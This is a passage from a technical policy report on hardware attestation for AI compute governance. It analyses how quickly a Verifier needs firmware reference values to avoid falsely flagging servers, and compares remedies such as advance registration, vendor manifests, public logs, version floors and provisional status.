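| 6 hours | 1,250 × 0.25² / 2 | 39 |
| 1 hour | 1,250 × (1/24)² / 2 | 1.1 |

Setting the number of false flags to one and solving for the lag gives

L = √(2T/r) = √(2/1,250) = 0.04 days

or about 58 minutes. An average of one false flag still leaves a 63% chance of at least one in any given rollout. To get that chance down to 5%, the value has to arrive within 13 minutes.

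Baker and colleagues suggest randomly timed challenges as one way to check that approved firmware is always present. If the Verifier challenged each server once a day on average, at completely unpredictable times, some servers would get two challenges in a day and others none. With a two-day lag, the Verifier would then flag about 1,420 servers instead of 1,875. With a one-hour lag, it would still flag about one server, so the deadline hardly changes.

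The allowable lag changes a lot if the Verifier checks each server as soon as it restarts. Every server that restarts before the new value arrives fails, so the number of false flags is *rL*. Keeping that number below one requires a lag of less than 1/1,250 of a day, or about 69 seconds.

Emailing a manifest to an office can't reliably meet either deadline. An automatic feed could meet the 58-minute deadline on most days, but a six-hour outage at the wrong time would cause the Verifier to flag 39 honest servers. To be safe, the Verifier must have the new value before the first server restarts. If caches can delay new values, it must have the value even sooner, by up to an hour in the earlier example.

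### Faster rollouts and more updates

The faster the rollout, the less time the Verifier has:

| Length of rollout | Servers per day | False flags, 1-hour lag | False flags, 6-hour lag | False flags, 2-day lag | Lag that gives one false flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 417 | 0.4 | 13 | 625 | 100 minutes |
| 10 days | 1,250 | 1.1 | 39 | 1,875 | 58 minutes |
| 2 days | 6,250 | 5 | 195 | 9,375 | 26 minutes |
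| 1 day | 12,500 | 11 | 391 | 12,500 | 18 minutes |

A two-day lag is longer than the one-day rollout, so the whole fleet fails. The deadline scales with the square root of the rollout's length, so a rollout ten times as fast leaves about a third of the time. With a check at every restart, the square root no longer applies, and the one-day rollout would leave seven seconds.

False flags also add up over the year. With 17 to 20 separate vendor releases and a two-day lag each time, the example fleet would produce about 32,000 to 37,500 of them, or two to three for every server. To average only one a year with *n* updates, the lag has to be

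L = √(2T/(rn))

which is 29 minutes for four updates a year and 13 minutes for 20. A regulator responsible for ten such fleets would oversee 200 rollouts a year and have about four minutes.

The Verifier could reduce false flags by challenging servers less often. With weekly challenges, a two-day lag would falsely flag 357 servers per rollout, and the lag that produces one false flag would rise to two and a half hours. But an altered server could then go a week without a check, which is a serious drawback.

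The steady rate is a simplification. An operator that updates a test group of 50 servers and waits until the outside Verifier recognises them gets at most 50 false flags, however late the new value arrives. A regulator could require this pause, which also catches a manifest with the wrong hash.

On-site inspections need current values too. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors could screen chips by serial number and then confirm them by cryptographic attestation, since smugglers can forge serial numbers. If the inspectors also check firmware and arrive on the fifth day of a ten-day rollout with a week-old list, about half the servers they sample will have a measurement that isn't on it.

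### Registering values in advance

Advance registration means the Verifier accepts a value before any server uses it. The operator follows the safe rollout order described earlier, and the Verifier also returns a signed, timestamped receipt once it has loaded the manifest.

If a server fails, the operator and the Verifier can use the receipt to settle who was at fault. The Verifier is at fault if the failure happened because it lost a value it had acknowledged, and the operator is at fault if it started without a receipt.

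Registration should take minutes, but only if it is automated. If staff process manifests by hand on weekdays, one that arrives on Friday evening could wait 60 hours. An operator that installed the update anyway would have about 2,500 servers falsely flagged, while one that waited would leave 12,500 servers without the update for two and a half days. Staff should handle the exceptions, such as a manifest from an unknown signer.

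A hash reveals nothing useful about the firmware's contents, so vendors can register it before announcing a release. But an operator could also register the hash of a hidden build it plans to cheat with. The Verifier therefore needs to know who vouches for each hash, and should delete any that no server has used within, say, 60 days.

### Direct supply by the vendor

The vendor can register each value once for all operators and Verifiers, and an operator that forgets or refuses to cooperate can't delay registration. NVIDIA's public manifest service already works this way for its GPUs and network cards. If the vendor publishes the manifest before customers can download the firmware, the reference lag is zero apart from caching.

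An outside Verifier can test whether a vendor manages this. It can compare the update time in each reply from NVIDIA's service with the firmware's release date, although a later correction to the manifest would make the lag look longer than it was.

According to the IETF wiki, the certificate for signing one family of network-card manifests is valid from January 2025 to the end of 2039. Its expiry therefore does little to retire old manifests, and the Verifier still needs minimum versions.

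### Public append-only logs

Anybody can read an append-only log, and nobody can change or remove an entry without detection. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. Changing any entry changes that final value. Proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular hash takes only 20 intermediate hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A server could send this proof with its Evidence.

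Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, is a working precedent. When Apple announced it in June 2024, it promised to list the measurements of all the software on these servers in a public append-only log. A user's device sends requests only to servers that can attest that they are running software listed in the log. Apple therefore has to log a release's measurements before the release can handle requests.

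Inspection can come after logging. Apple committed to publishing the software images for researchers within 90 days of logging them, or once the relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. Separating the two steps lets Apple release a fix without waiting for outsiders to study it, while making it hard to target a few users with a secret version.

The precedent is limited because Apple designs the servers, writes their software and makes the devices that check them, whereas an AI server has components from many companies, each of which would have to log its releases. A dishonest log operator might also show different versions of the log to different readers, though independent monitors can catch this by comparing the final values they receive.

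A log is useful to an outside Verifier mainly because nobody can dispute its dates. Red Hat proposes using Rekor, an existing public log, for policy signatures. If the Verifier used Rekor for reference values, an operator could not add a hash after being caught and then claim to have registered it before the rollout.

### Version floors

Under a minimum-version rule, it does not matter how late the verifier learns the values for routine updates to that component. Petrie and Aarne describe how the chip itself could enforce the minimum. The chip needs a new licence from time to time, and each licence specifies the lowest firmware version that may run. A chip with a three-month licence could keep running older firmware for up to three months after the minimum is raised. Shorter licences enforce a new minimum sooner but are more work for the operator.

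An outside Verifier takes a larger risk with floors than an operator does, because a floor admits any special build that the vendor has signed for one customer or government. Also requiring every build to appear in a public log would expose such a build, but each release would again have to be registered.

### A time-limited provisional status

The Verifier can also give a server with an unrecognised measurement a provisional status for a fixed period, such as 24 hours. If a matching reference value arrives in time, the Verifier re-checks the stored Evidence and the server passes. If not, the Verifier reports a failure.

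With a grace period of *P* days, the same formulas give the number of false flags, with *L* − *P* in place of *L*. In the example fleet, a two-day lag with a one-day grace period produces 625 false flags instead of 1,875. If the grace period is at least as long as the lag, there are no false flags.

An attacker gets the same grace period, and the example fleet provides 2.4 million accelerator-hours in one day. That may be tolerable for the agreements that Baker and colleagues consider, which involve thousands of chips running for several months, but not if the main worry is model theft, which could take less than a day.

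The status needs conditions, or an operator could install a new unknown build every morning and never fail:

- The operator must have announced the release and its hash before the rollout.
- The Evidence must have a valid signature from a genuine device and answer a fresh challenge.
- The period starts with the server's first unrecognised measurement and does not restart if the measurement changes again.
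- Each server has a yearly limit. At one day for each of 20 updates, a server could otherwise spend over 5% of the year in provisional status.

Red Hat's design for stored Evidence suits this arrangement because it separates collecting Evidence from evaluating it. The collecting system does not need a current list of reference values, and several tools can evaluate the same records at different times. Two rival states could each check the same records against their own list. Both would still need to trust the record that links signing keys to TPMs, so the operator should not be the only party keeping that record.

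| Remedy | False flags it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advance registration | All, if the value is correct | Can delay urgent updates |
| Direct supply by the vendor | All, if the manifest comes out before the firmware | Does not cover the operator's own software |
| Public log | All, if servers can run only logged releases | Does not show that a logged release is safe |
| Version floor | All for routine updates | Accepts every signed build above the minimum |
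| Provisional status | Those from lags shorter than the grace period | Gives an attacker the same period |

A Verifier would do best to combine advance registration with direct supply by the vendor, and keep provisional status for exceptions.

### Emergency patches and private firmware

Suppose attackers are already exploiting a flaw when the vendor releases a fix at 09:00, and the operator wants all 12,500 servers updated by the next morning. With daily challenges, the Verifier has 18 minutes to get the new reference values. If the regulator instead requires three days' notice, the delay adds 37,500 server-days of exposure to the attack.

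The vendor can avoid this by sending the hash to Verifiers shortly before it releases the fix. The hash does not reveal the flaw, though a leak about an unscheduled release might prompt attackers to act sooner. If the vendor has no time for this, provisional status covers the gap, and the Verifier can raise the minimum version after the rollout.

Emergencies are harder to handle in a system where states must approve firmware. In the basic version described in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, every approver must sign each update, and agreement takes longer as the number of approvers grows. A majority could extend the life of the old firmware during negotiations, but that leaves the security flaw in place. Petrie and Aarne would allow different approval thresholds for different types of update. A lower threshold would suit security fixes, if the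 parties could agree on what counts as one.

An operator that rebuilds its own operating-system image every week adds 52 values a year that no vendor can supply, more than all the vendor releases counted earlier. The Verifier can reduce this number by checking less of the software. Baker and colleagues note that a hypervisor, the layer that keeps virtual machines apart, can consist of tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with millions for Linux. If the hypervisor alone can enforce the rules, the Verifier needs values only for the hypervisor and the layers beneath it, and the operator can freely change its operating system above them.

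Some operators will not let outsiders read their firmware at all, particularly if they are governments. The joint method that Baker and colleagues suggest might then proceed as follows:

1. The two sides choose a computer that both trust to keep secrets.
2. The Prover loads its firmware in encrypted form.
3. The computer emulates the boot and outputs only the resulting measurements.
4. Both sides sign the measurements as reference values.

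This shows which hash belongs to the firmware the Prover loaded, but not whether the firmware is harmless. The Verifier would have to test for that inside the same computer, with results as short as "pass" or "fail". Baker and colleagues also warn that technology for keeping data confidential is secure only if the Verifier has other reasons to trust the underlying hardware and software. The computer would need its own reference values, and the two sides would have to repeat the procedure for every release.

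### Who may supply the values

Suppose an operator writes firmware that hides some of its training runs and registers the firmware's hash as "version 3.2". Every server then passes on time, with no false flags. If the Verifier gets its reference values from the operator alone, a pass shows only that the servers match what the operator declared.

The Verifier can still detect changes that a third party makes, as well as servers that differ from the rest, and the operator can't later deny having used version 3.2. But the Verifier can't detect an operator that cheats consistently. Google, which generates the policies for its own machines, notes that software attestation is only as good as the infrastructure that builds the software. An outsider who accepted an operator's policies would be relying on the operator's build infrastructure too.

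Methods that do not use hashes have the same weakness. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether measurements of a GPU's electrical current can confirm what the GPU is computing. With this method, an incomplete reference causes false alarms about honest work, and an operator can corrupt a reference recorded on its own chips.

Vendor signatures are the quickest way to get independent values, adding almost no delay because the vendor's build system can produce the manifest along with the firmware. Values from an aggregator need the deep-trust check that Howard and colleagues describe. The Verifier still has to trust the vendor, which is reasonable for a regulator in the vendor's own country, but a rival state might fear that the vendor's government had ordered a back door.

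Reproducible builds reduce this dependence if the vendor shares its source code with an auditor. The auditor can run an automated rebuild before the release, perhaps in a few hours, but somebody still has to read the code.

The Open Compute Project's SAFE programme (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), which started in 2023, organises reviews of this kind. A device maker hires an approved security firm to examine its firmware. The firm issues a short signed report that identifies the firmware by its hash and lists the remaining problems. A Verifier can treat the report as an Endorsement that applies only to that hash. However, the device maker chooses and pays the reviewer, so a treaty body might want to appoint its own. Avellar and Grunewald note that US export controls do not yet have a system for accrediting outside auditors.

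Review is slow compared with the release schedule. Server firmware comes out about every 13 weeks, so if review takes six weeks, an operator that installs each release immediately would run unreviewed firmware almost half the time. GPU drivers come out every six to nine weeks, so their review would finish at most three weeks before the next release. The operator could avoid running unreviewed releases by waiting for each review, but this would leave the example fleet without each fix for an extra 525,000 server-days.

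| Basis for the value | What a match shows | Delay before the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's declaration | The server runs what the operator declared | None |
| Vendor's signature | The server runs a build that the vendor issued | Minutes |
| Independent rebuild | The build comes from the source code that the auditor received | Hours, if automated |
| Independent review | A reviewer has examined this firmware | Weeks |
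| Joint creation by both sides | The server runs the firmware that the operator loaded in the joint session | One session per release |

None of these methods covers the first code to run in the boot chain, because nothing measures it. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting malicious instructions in that first code may require taking sample chips apart and scanning the memory that holds it.

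A domestic regulator could accept a vendor's signature immediately and require an independent review within 90 days, much as Apple logs its software first and lets researchers inspect it later. If the review found a serious problem, the regulator would raise the minimum version. Operators' own images would need an independent rebuild before each rollout.

Rival states may want the review finished before anyone installs the firmware. They could make this manageable by limiting routine updates to one a quarter, which leaves enough time for a six-week review. Ordinary fixes would arrive up to four and a half months late, and the states would need to agree on an exception for emergencies. That exception would be the easiest way to cheat, so they should limit how often each side can use it and review every emergency release afterwards.
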